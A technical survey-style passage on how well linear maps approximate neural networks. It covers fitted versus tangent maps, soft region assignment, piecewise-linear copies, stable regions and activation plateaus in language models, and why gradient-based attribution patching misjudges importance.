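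A fitted map is a different object from a tangent map. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived the best least-squares map exactly for inputs with a Gaussian distribution. By a result known as Stein's lemma, the covariance between a neuron's output and an input equals the covariance between its pre-activation and that input, multiplied by the neuron's average slope. For an MLP with one hidden layer, the fitted matrix is therefore

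$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(z)]\big)\,W_1 .$$

This is the Jacobian averaged over all inputs. The constant term makes the average output correct, but not necessarily the output at any particular input.

A single GELU neuron with standard normal pre-activations shows how a line fitted over the input distribution differs from the tangent at a point. The neuron's average slope is 0.5, and the fitted line is $0.282 + 0.5z$. At $z = 0$ this line has the same slope as the tangent, but it is off by 0.28 while the tangent is exact. At $z = 1$ the neuron's slope is 1.083, more than twice that of the fitted line. The line still accounts for 72% of the variance in the neuron's output. A line fitted to ReLU accounts for 73%, so a good linear fit does not show that a function is smooth.

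Nor does a good fit show that the fitted slope is right anywhere. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. For long steps, however, a good fit is worth more than a good tangent. If a linear map with matrix $W$ errs by at most $e$ at both $x$ and $x'$, then

$$\big\lVert f(x') - f(x) - W(x' - x)\big\rVert \le 2e ,$$

however far apart the two points are. Activation patching often replaces one real activation with another, and a map that fits real activations well can predict the effect on that layer even if the distance is far beyond the tangent map's radius.

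Belrose and Rigg provide evidence that fitted maps can also identify what a network relies on. They fitted a linear map to a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits, then removed the map's most important input directions from the test images. Removing four directions brought the original network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten left accuracy close to chance, although people could still read the digits.

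Balogh measured only small average increases in loss, which shows that, on typical text, much of what those MLPs contribute to the prediction is close to linear in their inputs. The average hides exceptions, however. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP with a linear map raised the median token's loss by 0.003, but raised it by at least 0.45 for 5% of tokens. Balogh could not predict the exceptions from the token's identity, since lists compiled from one set of texts were useless on another. Sorting activations into 20 clusters did not isolate them either, because every cluster contained both inputs on which the linear map worked and inputs on which it failed.

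If replacing a layer with a linear approximation does little harm, that can also mean the layer matters little. Balogh notes that if an MLP adds only a small vector to a large residual stream, the layer as a whole is nearly linear however nonlinear the MLP is. Balogh also suggests that many GELU neurons operate where the function is nearly straight, and that the remaining errors average out over thousands of neurons. A third argument, that bilinear MLPs also work well in language models, does not support the conclusion, because a bilinear layer is quadratic in its input.

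The errors also compound from layer to layer. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 4 to 15 with a fitted map raises perplexity by at most about 2.5%. Twelve such increases would multiply to about 34%, but when Balogh replaced all twelve MLPs at once, without further training, perplexity rose by 246%. Each map was fitted to the intact model's activations, and the earlier replacements changed the later maps' inputs.

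## Substitutes for the partition into regions

Linear neighborhoods overlap, so they do not partition a network's inputs as the regions of a ReLU network do. Researchers have tried several ways to recover a partition for smooth networks. One is to keep the ReLU network's regions but let each input belong to all of them with different probabilities. Another is to build a piecewise-linear copy of the smooth network and use its regions. A third is to drop the requirement of linearity and look for regions where the model's output barely changes.

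### Soft assignment

A ReLU neuron with pre-activation $z = w\cdot x + b$ outputs one of two affine functions of the input, 0 or $z$. Its output is $tz$, where the gate $t$ is 0 or 1.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, replace this choice with a probability. Imagine that the input $x$ came from one of two round Gaussian clouds with unit variance, one centered at the origin and the other at $w$. Suppose also that, before anyone sees $x$, the odds in favor of the cloud at $w$ are $e^{\,b + \lVert w\rVert^2/2}$. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after seeing $x$:

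$$\log\frac{t}{1-t} = \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert x - w\rVert^2 + b + \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 = w\cdot x + b = z .$$

Hence $t = \sigma(z)$, and the weighted output $tz$ is $z\,\sigma(z)$, which is SiLU. The hard version picks the more probable cloud and gives ReLU.

The first neuron of the two-neuron network has $w = (1,1)$ and $b = -1$, so the prior odds are even and the neuron's ReLU boundary is the line midway between the origin and $(1,1)$. The point $(2, 0.5)$ is closer to $(1,1)$ than to the origin, and the neuron is "on" there with probability $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$. The clouds are used only to derive the formula, and a network's real inputs need not look like them.

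Balestriero and Baraniuk also connect the hard and soft versions through a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For a ReLU neuron, they choose $t$ to maximize

$$\beta\, t z + (1-\beta)\, H(t), \qquad H(t) = -t\log t - (1-t)\log(1-t) .$$

The term $tz$ rewards choosing the larger affine function, and the entropy $H(t)$ rewards indecision. Setting the derivative to zero gives $t = \sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,z\big)$.

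| $\beta$ | Probability of "on" at $z = 1$ | Output at $z = 1$ | Output at $z = -1$ | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | the line $z/2$ |
| 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.583 | −0.417 | Swish with factor 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | −0.269 | SiLU |
| 0.75 | 0.953 | 0.953 | −0.047 | Swish with factor 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ReLU |

GELU is not exactly a member of this family, but the function with $\beta = 0.63$ stays within about 0.02 of it.

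This was the earlier work that Black and colleagues had in mind for extending polytopes to smooth activations. An input would then have a probability for each region, and its affine map would be the average of all the regions' maps, weighted by those probabilities. For the two-neuron network with SiLU at $(2, 0.5)$, the neurons are on with probabilities 0.82 and 0.73. If we treat them as independent, the four regions have these probabilities:

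| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Probability | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.60 | $x_1 + 7x_2 - 2$ |
| on | off | 0.22 | $3x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$ |
| off | on | 0.13 | $-2x_1 + 4x_2 + 1$ |
| off | off | 0.05 | $1$ |

The weighted average is $0.99x_1 + 5.38x_2 - 1.45$. At $(2, 0.5)$ it equals the SiLU network's output, 3.22. But the network's Jacobian there is $(1.27, 6.83)$, not $(0.99, 5.38)$, because the probabilities also change with the input. For a layer of SiLU neurons, the averaged map is the same as the gate-frozen map. This map predicts that raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the output by 1.61, while the true change is 1.94.

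For a single SiLU neuron, the averaged map gives the exact slope at the region boundary, even though the assignment is least certain there. The part of the slope it misses is $z\,\sigma'(z)$, which is zero at the boundary, $z = 0$, and largest in magnitude, at 0.22, near $z = \pm 1.54$, where the more probable assignment has a probability of 82%.

Soft assignment describes the network's output exactly, but it no longer divides the inputs into separate groups. Every input has some probability of belonging to every region, and a layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ on/off patterns. Taking the most probable pattern restores sharp boundaries, but the network is nonlinear within each region. The probabilities are still a useful supplement to the pattern because, as Balestriero and Baraniuk note, a hard assignment doesn't show how close an input is to a boundary.

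Their theory covers layers built from convex piecewise-affine functions, which excludes gated layers. A SwiGLU unit with gate pre-activation $g$ and linear branch $\ell$ outputs $\sigma(g)\,g\,\ell$. This is an average of zero and $g\ell$, weighted by $\sigma(g)$, and $g\ell$ is quadratic, not affine.

### Piecewise-linear copies

In *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020) replace the smooth network with a piecewise-linear copy. The copy keeps the original weights, but each neuron gets its own piecewise-linear activation function, made of segments of lines tangent to the smooth one. The copy's linear regions are therefore exact polytopes.

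The construction starts with one tangent line per neuron, taken at a pre-activation of zero. An algorithm then adds tangents one at a time, starting with the neurons where a new segment helps most. It places each tangent at the point that most reduces the neuron's expected error, given the distribution of its activations on the training data. It stops when the average difference between the copy's outputs and the original's over the training data is at most a tolerance $\lambda$.

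How many segments this takes depends on the tolerance. By the earlier formula for the guaranteed radius, a tangent to a curve with second derivative $c$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of it over a width of about

$$h = \sqrt{8\varepsilon/c} .$$

Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller therefore requires about ten times as many segments. The table shows this for SiLU with pre-activations between −1 and 1. The third column gives the number of regions that the two-neuron network's copy has in the part of the plane where both pre-activations lie in that range.

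| Tolerance per neuron | Segments per neuron | Regions of the copy | Largest error in a neuron's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5 | about 25 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | about 46 | about 2,100 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | about 460 | about 210,000 | 0.001 |

The ReLU network has four regions there at any tolerance. For the SiLU network, the count grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks, while a loose enough tolerance allows a piecewise-linear copy with a single region. As the tolerance shrinks, the copy's slopes also improve more slowly than its outputs. A copy that matches the network's values to within 0.0001 per neuron can still be wrong by 0.01 in each neuron's slope, which matters when using the copy to read off Jacobians.

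More inputs and layers make the growth much faster. Hu and colleagues prove that a copy with $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers has at most

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} k_{ij} - m_i + 1\Big)^{d}$$

regions, where layer $i$ has $m_i$ neurons and neuron $j$ in it has $k_{ij}$ segments. If every $k_{ij}$ grows tenfold, the bound grows by a factor of roughly $10^{dL}$.

Hu and colleagues define a network's complexity relative to $\lambda$, as the logarithm of the bound, and use it to compare networks at the same tolerance. They recommend a $\lambda$ at which the error curve has flattened out, and use 0.1 throughout. In one experiment, they trained a small tanh network to separate two crescent-shaped sets of points in the plane, with and without methods that discourage overfitting.

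| Training | Complexity | Regions of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.17 | 45,772 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 26.55 | 545 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 25.78 | 382 |
| L1 penalty adjusted for each neuron | 25.11 | 356 |
| Removing highly nonlinear neurons | 25.02 | 182 |

The complexity measure and the region count rank the five networks in the same order, and a difference in the count of 84 times or more is probably too large to be an effect of the tolerance. A piecewise-linear copy is best used for comparing networks in this way. It is much weaker evidence that two particular inputs lie in the same region, because a slightly smaller tolerance can put a boundary between them.

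The tolerance also applies only to the average error. For nine networks trained on images, the copy's average error was always just below 0.1 on both training and test images, but individual inputs could still have large errors. Hu and colleagues tested only fully connected sigmoid and tanh networks with at most six hidden layers. In a language model, replacing SiLU with line segments would make a SwiGLU unit piecewise quadratic, like ReGLU. Extending the method to such a model would therefore also require linear approximations of the products in gates and attention, which would add more regions and another tolerance.

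### Stable regions in language models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, look for boundaries in a model's behavior instead of in its activation functions. They define a stable region as a set of internal activations over which the output barely changes, with boundaries where it changes sharply.

Their experiment uses activation patching. They run a model on two prompts and record the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, which gives two vectors $A$ and $B$. They then rerun the first prompt with its activation replaced by

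$$A + \alpha\,(B - A)$$

for 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For each value, they measure the Euclidean distance $d(\alpha)$ between the resulting final-layer activation and the one from the unmodified run. Dividing by $d(1)$ gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1.

In one pair, the prompts are "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". Qwen2-0.5B's top predictions are "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. As $\alpha$ rises, the curve stays nearly flat, jumps, and is nearly flat again. The difference between the two predicted tokens' scores changes in a similar way, so the jump also appears in the model's predictions. For another pair of prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve is close to a straight line.

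Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The median curve was steeper in larger models. They also had earlier checkpoints for OLMo, in which the curve was almost straight before training and became steeper during training. It stopped getting steeper earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. Two-dimensional slices through three activations changed in the same way, from smooth gradients to distinct patches with narrow borders.

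The median curve may be steeper because the model has more boundaries, so that more pairs are on opposite sides of one, or because the existing boundaries are sharper. The slices suggest that boundaries sharpen, and a few give weak evidence that regions also split.

### Stable is not the same as linear

In a linear region, the output changes at a constant rate, which can be large. In a stable region, the output hardly changes at all. A small ReLU network separates the two ideas:

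$$f(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(10\alpha - 4.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(10\alpha - 5.5) .$$

This function is 0 until $\alpha = 0.45$, rises linearly to 1 at $\alpha = 0.55$, and stays there. It has three linear regions but only two stable regions, and the middle linear region is the boundary between them. The smooth function $\sigma(20\alpha - 10)$ has no linear regions, but it stays below 0.02 until $\alpha = 0.3$ and above 0.98 after $\alpha = 0.7$, so it also has two stable regions.

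The meaning of "barely changing" again depends on a tolerance, but the exact choice matters less when the jump is sharp. The smooth function has covered 10% of its rise at $\alpha = 0.39$ and 90% at $\alpha = 0.61$, so any threshold between 10% and 90% finds one boundary, near the middle. On a straight line, thresholds of 10% and 90% would put the boundary at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. This lower sensitivity to the tolerance is an advantage over piecewise-linear copies, where each reduction in tolerance adds boundaries.

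Janiak and colleagues take a straight curve to mean that both prompts probably lie in the same stable region. That conclusion requires the curve's final value, $d(1)$, to be small, but they divide every curve by this value, which removes the information about how far the output moved. A straight curve could therefore come from an output that barely moves or from one that moves a long way at a steady rate. Untrained models also produce nearly straight curves, and according to the same paper they have no stable regions.

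It is also unclear whether the regions follow meaning. Janiak and colleagues sorted pairs by the steepest slope of their curves, where a straight line has slope 1. Pairs with slopes below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, and those with slopes above 10 had different last tokens. One low-slope pair, "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", has little in common except the final "the". After a single layer, the activation at the last position probably still represents mostly the token, so the boundaries in this experiment may separate tokens more than meanings.

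### Counting gates that change sign

Janiak and colleagues compared the sizes of stable regions and of the polytopes defined by on/off patterns. For each pair of prompts, they recorded the signs of the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B at both ends of the interpolation. Typically hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates had changed sign, although the output curve suggested that the path had crossed only one boundary between stable regions. They call the count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, since it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that switched and switched back.

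These sign patterns do not define linear regions, because Qwen2's MLPs have smooth, multiplicative gates. The comparison still shows that many gates can switch without producing a separate jump in the output. A gate contributes almost nothing as it passes through zero, and its later contribution may be small or cancel against those of other gates.

But comparing only the endpoints doesn't show where on the path the gates switch. If they all switched during the jump, each flat part could lie within a single sign pattern, and a stable region need not contain many polytopes. This is plausible in the last layer, because its input has already passed through all the earlier layers and may be nearly constant on either side of the jump.

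In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) counted sign changes at each step of such a path in GPT-2 Large, which uses GELU, and divided each count by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This density had a medium-sized peak at the jump in most layers, and no such peak when the output curve was straight. Sign boundaries therefore seem to cluster at stable boundaries, which is consistent with the higher density that Black and colleagues found between images of different classes. The peak's medium size suggests that some gates also switch within the plateaus, the flat parts of the curve, but Shinkle and Heimersheim do not report how many.

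### How plateaus form

Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced where the plateaus come from by recording activations after each layer of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper with every layer. The number of layers between the patch and the measurement mattered most, although early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones.

To find which component causes the plateaus, they froze the output of either the attention blocks or the MLPs at its average over the whole path. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus. Layer normalization does not seem to be necessary, because a version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost identical curves. However, that version began as an ordinary GPT-2, and during further training its MLPs may have learned to do some of what layer normalization did.

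A simple model shows how layers without sharp edges can combine to produce a sharp jump. Suppose that each layer moves a point at position $\alpha$ between the two prompts to position $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$. This curve has slope 0 at the ends and 1.5 in the middle. After three layers, a point that started at 0.25 is at 0.012, and after ten layers the slope in the middle is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

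Shinkle and Heimersheim's measurements are consistent with this. The Frobenius norm of the MLPs' Jacobians peaks at the jump. The peak is narrower in deeper layers, but they would expect this even if the MLPs there were no more sharply sensitive, because earlier layers have already moved most of the points toward one end or the other.

### Plateaus around real and synthetic activations

A straight path between two prompts explores only one direction from each activation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, instead moved single activations in GPT-2 small in random directions. Around activations from real text, the model's predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. The predictions began to change immediately when the starting points were artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as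 the real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that the result might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unusual inputs.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tried to build more realistic artificial activations by combining directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation with a small number of directions. Even when the frequencies of these directions and the angles between them matched those in real activations, the plateaus around the artificial activations were less pronounced. Plateaus therefore depend on some structure in real activations that these statistics do not capture.

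Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved activations around circles centered at the origin, which keeps their length constant, and measured how far the output moves per unit of angle. This speed is the size of the Jacobian's response along the path. Real activations lie in basins, where the speed is lower than in the surroundings.

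Real and artificial activations both lay in basins, so a low speed at one point did not distinguish them. They differed on circles drawn through two activations and sent through several layers. Two real activations usually had a barrier between them, a stretch of higher speed separating two basins, while two artificial activations generally shared one basin. Finlayson and colleagues then tried to tell real pairs from artificial ones by barrier height alone. The table gives the probability that a real pair has a higher barrier than an artificial one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

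| Artificial activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution with matched mean and covariance | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Coordinates shuffled among real activations | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

A second measure, the ratio of an activation's length after a layer to its length before, also separated real activations from artificial ones. At the best layer in each model, the score against the matched normal distribution was between 0.965 and 0.997. But the score varied greatly with depth, and in one late layer of Qwen 3 it was 0.478, no better than chance.

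The linear regions of a ReLU network cover its entire input space, including parts that no real input reaches. In these results, however, the barriers appear between real activations and are mostly absent between artificial ones with similar statistics. The partition, if it is one, therefore seems to cover only the part of the space that the model uses. The definition of a basin is also weaker than that of a stable region, because the speed in a basin only has to be lower than in its surroundings, not close to zero.

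### The shape of a plateau's edge

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far plateaus extend in different directions. They rotated an activation in an early layer toward a chosen direction and recorded how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. They compared directions in pairs, with the threshold set at half the largest response of the less responsive direction in each pair.

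They then rotated activations toward mixtures of the two directions. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two components of the rotation at which a mixture breaks the plateau, each divided by the value that breaks it along that direction alone. They fitted the results with the curve

$$u^p + v^p = 1 .$$

With $p = 2$, the edge is part of a circle in these units, so a mixture of the two directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone. With a larger $p$, the edge bulges outward, and a mixture has to go further to leave the plateau.

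Some of the directions Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested represent a known contrast, such as the average difference in activations between pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". For pairs of these directions in Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions and for differences between unrelated activations. The means for the contrast directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when they changed the layers, the threshold, the distance measure or the model.

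The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture of two directions has to go only about 5% further than a single direction. An ordinary ellipse could also produce this if the two directions move the output in partly opposite ways, because their effects would cancel slightly in the mixture. A correlation of −0.09 between them would be enough for the same 5%. Reversing one direction would change the sign of that correlation, so scanning both signs would help tell the explanations apart.

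A plateau-breaking angle can also exist without a plateau, because an output that moves at a constant rate still passes half of its maximum at some angle. The angle measures where a plateau ends only if the curve is flat before it.

### Effects of the distance measure, the model and the path

Heimersheim and Mendel's figure of 40 degrees comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It makes any smooth model look flat under small perturbations. The divergence is zero when the predictions are unchanged and cannot be negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. Suppose a model gives two tokens equal probability and a perturbation raises the score of one at a constant rate. The divergence is 0.005 when the score has risen by 0.2 and 0.43 when it has risen by 2, nearly 90 times as much.

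The comparison with artificial activations partly guards against this problem, since the same measure showed no plateau for them. Euclidean distance between late activations is still a better choice, because it grows in proportion to a small change. Giglemiani and colleagues preferred it because plots of KL divergence tend to obscure the structure of the plateaus. In their Euclidean plots, a plateau is a slow linear rise before a steep increase, so the output does change on a plateau, but less than it does beyond it.

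The evidence now covers more models than it did in 2024. Janiak and colleagues studied a handful of fairly small models and reported similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but gave no details of the exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, as well as in Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi models. The two experiments used different paths and different layers, and nobody has explained the earlier Gemma result. None of the models in these studies has more than 9 billion parameters. Heimersheim co-wrote every study of plateaus described here except the one by Finlayson and colleagues, so independent replication is still limited.

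The choice of path can also distort the curves. A straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length passes through a midpoint that is 29% shorter than either. After normalization, the direction turns twice as fast in the middle of the path as at the ends, which produces a mild jump even without any boundary. This effect is too weak to explain the steepest curves. If the output simply followed the direction, the relative slope in the middle would be about 1.3, but Janiak and colleagues found slopes above 10. Plateaus also appear on paths that keep the activation's length constant.

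Two activations on opposite sides of a jump may still belong to the same region. If the region is curved, the straight path between them can leave it and come back, while a longer path stays inside. Janiak and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of residual streams with between 896 and 4,096 dimensions, and these maps would show the longer path only if it lay in the chosen plane.

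## Why a single gradient can misjudge importance

On a plateau, the gradient is close to zero even though a larger change to the activation would alter the model's answer. Researchers who use gradients to judge which parts of a network matter can therefore overlook important ones. Some other causes of such mistakes also affect ReLU networks, even though the affine maps of those networks are exact.

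### Gradient times input and attribution patching

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that every attribution method that divides an output into shares compares the input with a reference, called the baseline, even if its users don't state one.

The simplest gradient method, gradient times input, gives input $i$ the score

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

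The gradient-times-input score, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, is the tangent map's estimate of how much the output would fall if $x_i$ dropped to zero, so the baseline is zero. For the linear function $3x_1 + 2x_2$, the scores are $3x_1$ and $2x_2$, which are exact.

Attribution patching applies the same idea to activations inside a model. Let $a$ be an activation on the Colosseum prompt and $a'$ its value on the Louvre prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast approximation to activation patching, estimates the change in the output score $M$ as

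$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot(a' - a).$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Nanda calculates that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much computation with activation patching as with this gradient method.

Both methods assume that the tangent map at the current activation holds over the whole change, however large it is.

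The estimate also depends on which prompt the gradient is taken on. Nanda patches activations from an original prompt into an altered one and takes the gradient on the altered prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patch in the opposite direction and take the gradient on the original prompt. For a linear model, the two estimates would differ only in sign.

### Saturation in smooth and piecewise-linear functions

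The function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.993 at $x = 1$. Its gradient, $5e^{-5x}$, is only 0.034 at $x = 1$. Gradient times input therefore gives $x$ a score of 0.034 there, although setting $x$ to zero would remove the entire output. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when the gradient is near zero at a point but a large change in the input would still change the output substantially.

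The tangent map at $x = 1$ errs by less than 0.05 as long as $x$ stays above about 0.52, so at that tolerance the linear neighborhood extends about 0.48 below $x = 1$. Setting $x$ to zero moves it about twice that far.

It may seem that the smooth curve is to blame, but a piecewise-linear function can saturate too. The function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ its gradient is exactly zero, yet moving $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1. The affine map at $x = 2$ is the constant 1, and it is perfectly accurate throughout its region, $x > 1$. It fails because the change leaves that region.

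The table compares both functions, and a version of the second with SiLU in place of ReLU, for changes in each direction.

| Function | Change in $x$ | Gradient at the start | Estimated change in output | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - e^{-5x}$ | 1 to 0 | 0.034 | −0.034 | −0.993 |
| $1 - e^{-5x}$ | 0 to 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.993 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
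| $1 - \mathrm{SiLU}(1-x)$ | 2 to 0 | 0.072 | −0.145 | −1 |
| $1 - \mathrm{SiLU}(1-x)$ | 0 to 2 | 0.928 | 1.855 | 1 |

Saturation thus comes from leaving the region or neighborhood in which the map holds, not from smoothness. Smoothing helps slightly, since the SiLU version has a small gradient at $x = 2$, where the ReLU version's gradient is zero. In the ReLU version, the neuron's pre-activation goes from −1 to 1, and the change of sign shows definitively that the old map no longer applies. With SiLU, the experimenter has to compare the size of the change with a radius that depends on a tolerance.

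The gradient misses the effect of a change that goes from the flat part to the steep part, and exaggerates the effect of a change in the other direction. Nanda considers exaggeration the lesser problem, because an experimenter who patches the highest-scoring components will discover which of them don't matter. The experimenter is unlikely to check a component that scores near zero.

### Errors without saturation

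A gradient can also be far from zero and still give a bad estimate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) illustrates this with an attention score, which is the product of a query and a key. If the input is $X = 3$, the query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, then the score is 180. The product rule gives a gradient of $4 \cdot 15 + 12 \cdot 5 = 120$, so gradient times input is 360. But setting $X$ to zero lowers the score by only 180. The estimate is twice the true effect because it counts the 180 twice, once through the query with the key fixed at 15 and once through the key with the query fixed at 12.

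Edin and colleagues correct for this by halving the gradient of each product, much like the half-rule in relevance patching. Halving is exact when $X$ falls to zero, but not for smaller changes. If $X$ falls from 3 to 2, the score falls by 100. The true gradient predicts a fall of 120, and the halved gradient predicts 60. Halving gives the better estimate only if $X$ falls below half its original value.

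With GELU or SiLU, the gradient estimate can have the wrong sign because GELU slopes downward below about −0.75 and SiLU below about −1.28. Suppose patching raises a GELU neuron's pre-activation from −1 to 1. The neuron's output rises by 1, from −0.159 to 0.841, but its slope at −1 is −0.083, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.167. The gate-frozen map predicts a rise of 0.317, which is too small but has the right sign. For a ReLU neuron, the slope at −1 is zero, so the gradient would predict no change.

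Patching the neuron's output instead of its pre-activation avoids this error, which is why Kramár and colleagues chose neuron outputs. But the activation functions of later neurons are still curved, and Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in attribution patching to the part of the network after the patched component.

Cancellation is a separate problem that can turn a small error into a large one. An activation usually affects the output both directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that read from it. Suppose a patch adds 10 to the score directly and subtracts 9 through one later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient is exact for the direct path but 10% too large for the indirect one, it gives $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true effect. If the indirect estimate is 20% too large, the total is −0.8. Neither path is saturated, and each estimate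 would be good enough for most purposes on its own.

### Saturated attention and the fixes in AtP\*

Attention weights are especially prone to saturation. If a head attends to two tokens and the difference between their scores is $s$, the weight on the first token is $\sigma(s)$. At $s = 5$ the weight is 0.993 and its slope is 0.0066. A patch that changes $s$ to −5 lowers the weight by 0.987, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.066, about a fifteenth as much.

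In 2024 Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention and cancellation as two common reasons attribution patching misses important components, and developed a fix for each. They called the corrected method AtP\*.

For a patched query or key, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat\Delta = \big(s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{original}}\big)\cdot\nabla_s M ,$$

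where $s$ is now the vector of attention weights. In the two-token example this gives the weight's full fall of 0.987. Making the correction for all queries and keys costs less than two forward passes. It covers only the softmax immediately after the patched query or key, so attention in later layers can still be saturated.

To address cancellation, they compute the gradient once for each layer, blocking it from passing through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example above, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10 instead of 0.1. With 24 layers, the average is 0.53 after a small adjustment for the component's own layer. This is much closer to the true effect of 1 and makes the component harder to overlook. This method requires one backward pass per layer, and taking absolute values removes the sign of the effect.

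Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with activation patching in Pythia language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and the patched activations came from a prompt about Beijing. In the 12-billion-parameter model, plain attribution patching ranked many important attention components far too low. Many of these were queries and keys that greatly changed an attention probability when patched, as saturation would predict. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

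There is less evidence about cancellation. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose rankings improved most when they blocked layers in turn. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so other paths must have canceled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so its improvement must have come from cancellation between indirect paths or from something else. Cancellation also varied between pairs of prompts, so blocking layers helped less when they averaged over many pairs.

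These tests measured how well the methods rank components. They did not measure whether an estimated effect had the right size.

### When several attention scores do the same job

Attention can also make both the gradient and the effect of an individual patch small. Edin and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If the first score drops sharply, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if the first two scores drop together, which moves weight to the third token.

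The general formula shows when this happens. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big).$$

The sum is the attention-weighted average of the $g_k$. If all the tokens that receive attention contribute equally, each $g_j$ equals this average, so these gradients are all zero no matter how much the output depends on attending to those tokens.

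The gradient also fails for a two-input version of the earlier ReLU function, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$, this function equals 1. Setting either input to zero leaves it at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero, which correctly predicts the effect of each single change but not of the joint change. Activation patching of one component at a time would also miss the joint effect, as would recomputing the softmax for one key at a time.

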